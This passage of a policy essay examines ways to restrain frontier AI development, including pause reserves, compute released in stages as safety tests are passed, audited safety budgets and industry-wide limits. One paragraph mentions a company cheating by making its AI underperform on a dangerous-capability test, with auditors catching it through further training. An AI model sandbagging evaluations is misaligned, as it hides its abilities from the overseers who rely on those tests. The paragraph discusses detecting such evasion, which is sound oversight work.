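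A company could also set aside cash that managers can spend only during a delay. Anthropic came close to this in its 2023 policy, which promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. A reserve of $65 billion would cover a year in which its revenue halved. The reserve would earn interest, so the direct cost would be small, about $0.5 billion a year in tax on that interest at a 4% interest rate and the 21% US corporate tax rate. The company would also give up any worthwhile projects it could not fund another way.

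A locked reserve would settle much of the conflict between preventing waste and protecting safety, because managers could not use it to build. Someone other than the managers, such as a trustee with clear rules for releasing the money, would have to hold it. Otherwise, managers could declare a pause whenever they ran short. They could also get around the reserve by borrowing more and spending the rest of their cash, so the company would also need a limit on debt and new compute contracts.

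Suppliers and investors could also release compute in stages, as a developer passes safety tests. AMD has already agreed to a similar arrangement, in which it invests as Anthropic deploys its chips. A safety version would depend on passing tests instead of deploying chips. If servers last six years, each idle month wastes about $140 million for every $10 billion spent on them. A developer could avoid most of that loss by using the new servers to run its existing models for customers until the tests were finished.

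Suppliers have no reason to volunteer for this, because they would lose sales if they failed a test. A government or a large investor would have to require it. A company could also cheat by making its AI underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, as *How to pace the US frontier* notes. The paper suggests that auditors could catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and looking for hidden abilities.

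The same proposals include an audited safety budget. A developer would have to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety research, starting at about 5% and rising to perhaps 25%, and outside auditors with access to its systems would verify this. Because safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, the company would also have to publish the results and most of the code, so using the safety budget to improve its products would help its competitors too. However, researchers might avoid studying the company's most advanced methods, since they would have to reveal them.

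For Anthropic, 5% of the commitments due in the first year would be about $3.5 billion, and 25% would be about $17.7 billion. AI Futures Project would combine the 25% share with a rule that at least 70% of compute must serve outside customers. That would leave only 5% for making models more capable, whereas Anthropic recently spent about 80% on all its research and development. These limits go far beyond capital discipline. Developers would keep their data centres and much of their revenue, but might have to cut prices to find enough customers for the extra capacity.

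Anthropic has proposed a weaker kind of audit. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent evaluators to publish reviews of developers' risk reports. Amodei has also committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators" with access similar to employees'. Such evaluators could check a safety budget if that were part of their job, but without a required minimum they could only report that the budget was small.

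Restraint by one company fails if its competitors carry on, and industry-wide limits address that problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, with all developers taking part and outsiders able to verify it. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

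Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland and Dario Amodei agree that a company cannot do this alone, so they disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is and whether China would accept a deal.

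A company could also lose less from a limit on everyone than from holding back alone. In the contest between four firms, halving everyone's spending raised each firm's expected profit from $50 billion to $125 billion. The extra three months of testing in the earlier example cost a developer $3 billion if it waited alone and $0.3 billion if all developers waited. Shareholders who want less waste and people who want slower progress could therefore support the same rule. But customers would wait longer for better products, and suppliers would sell fewer chips. Rivals that agreed on such a limit privately might break competition law, so they would need a government to impose or approve it.

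A limit on spending would still be a crude substitute for a limit on danger. AI Futures Project would eventually prefer the government to set a maximum risk for each developer and have independent assessors judge whether the developer had exceeded it. Its example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Three companies at that limit would together create a 30% chance of catastrophe over a year, if their risks were independent. The group chose the figure to show what might be achievable if China did not slow down, and it acknowledges that this risk is enormously high. Such a rule would forbid a cheap but dangerous project while allowing unlimited spending on safer methods.
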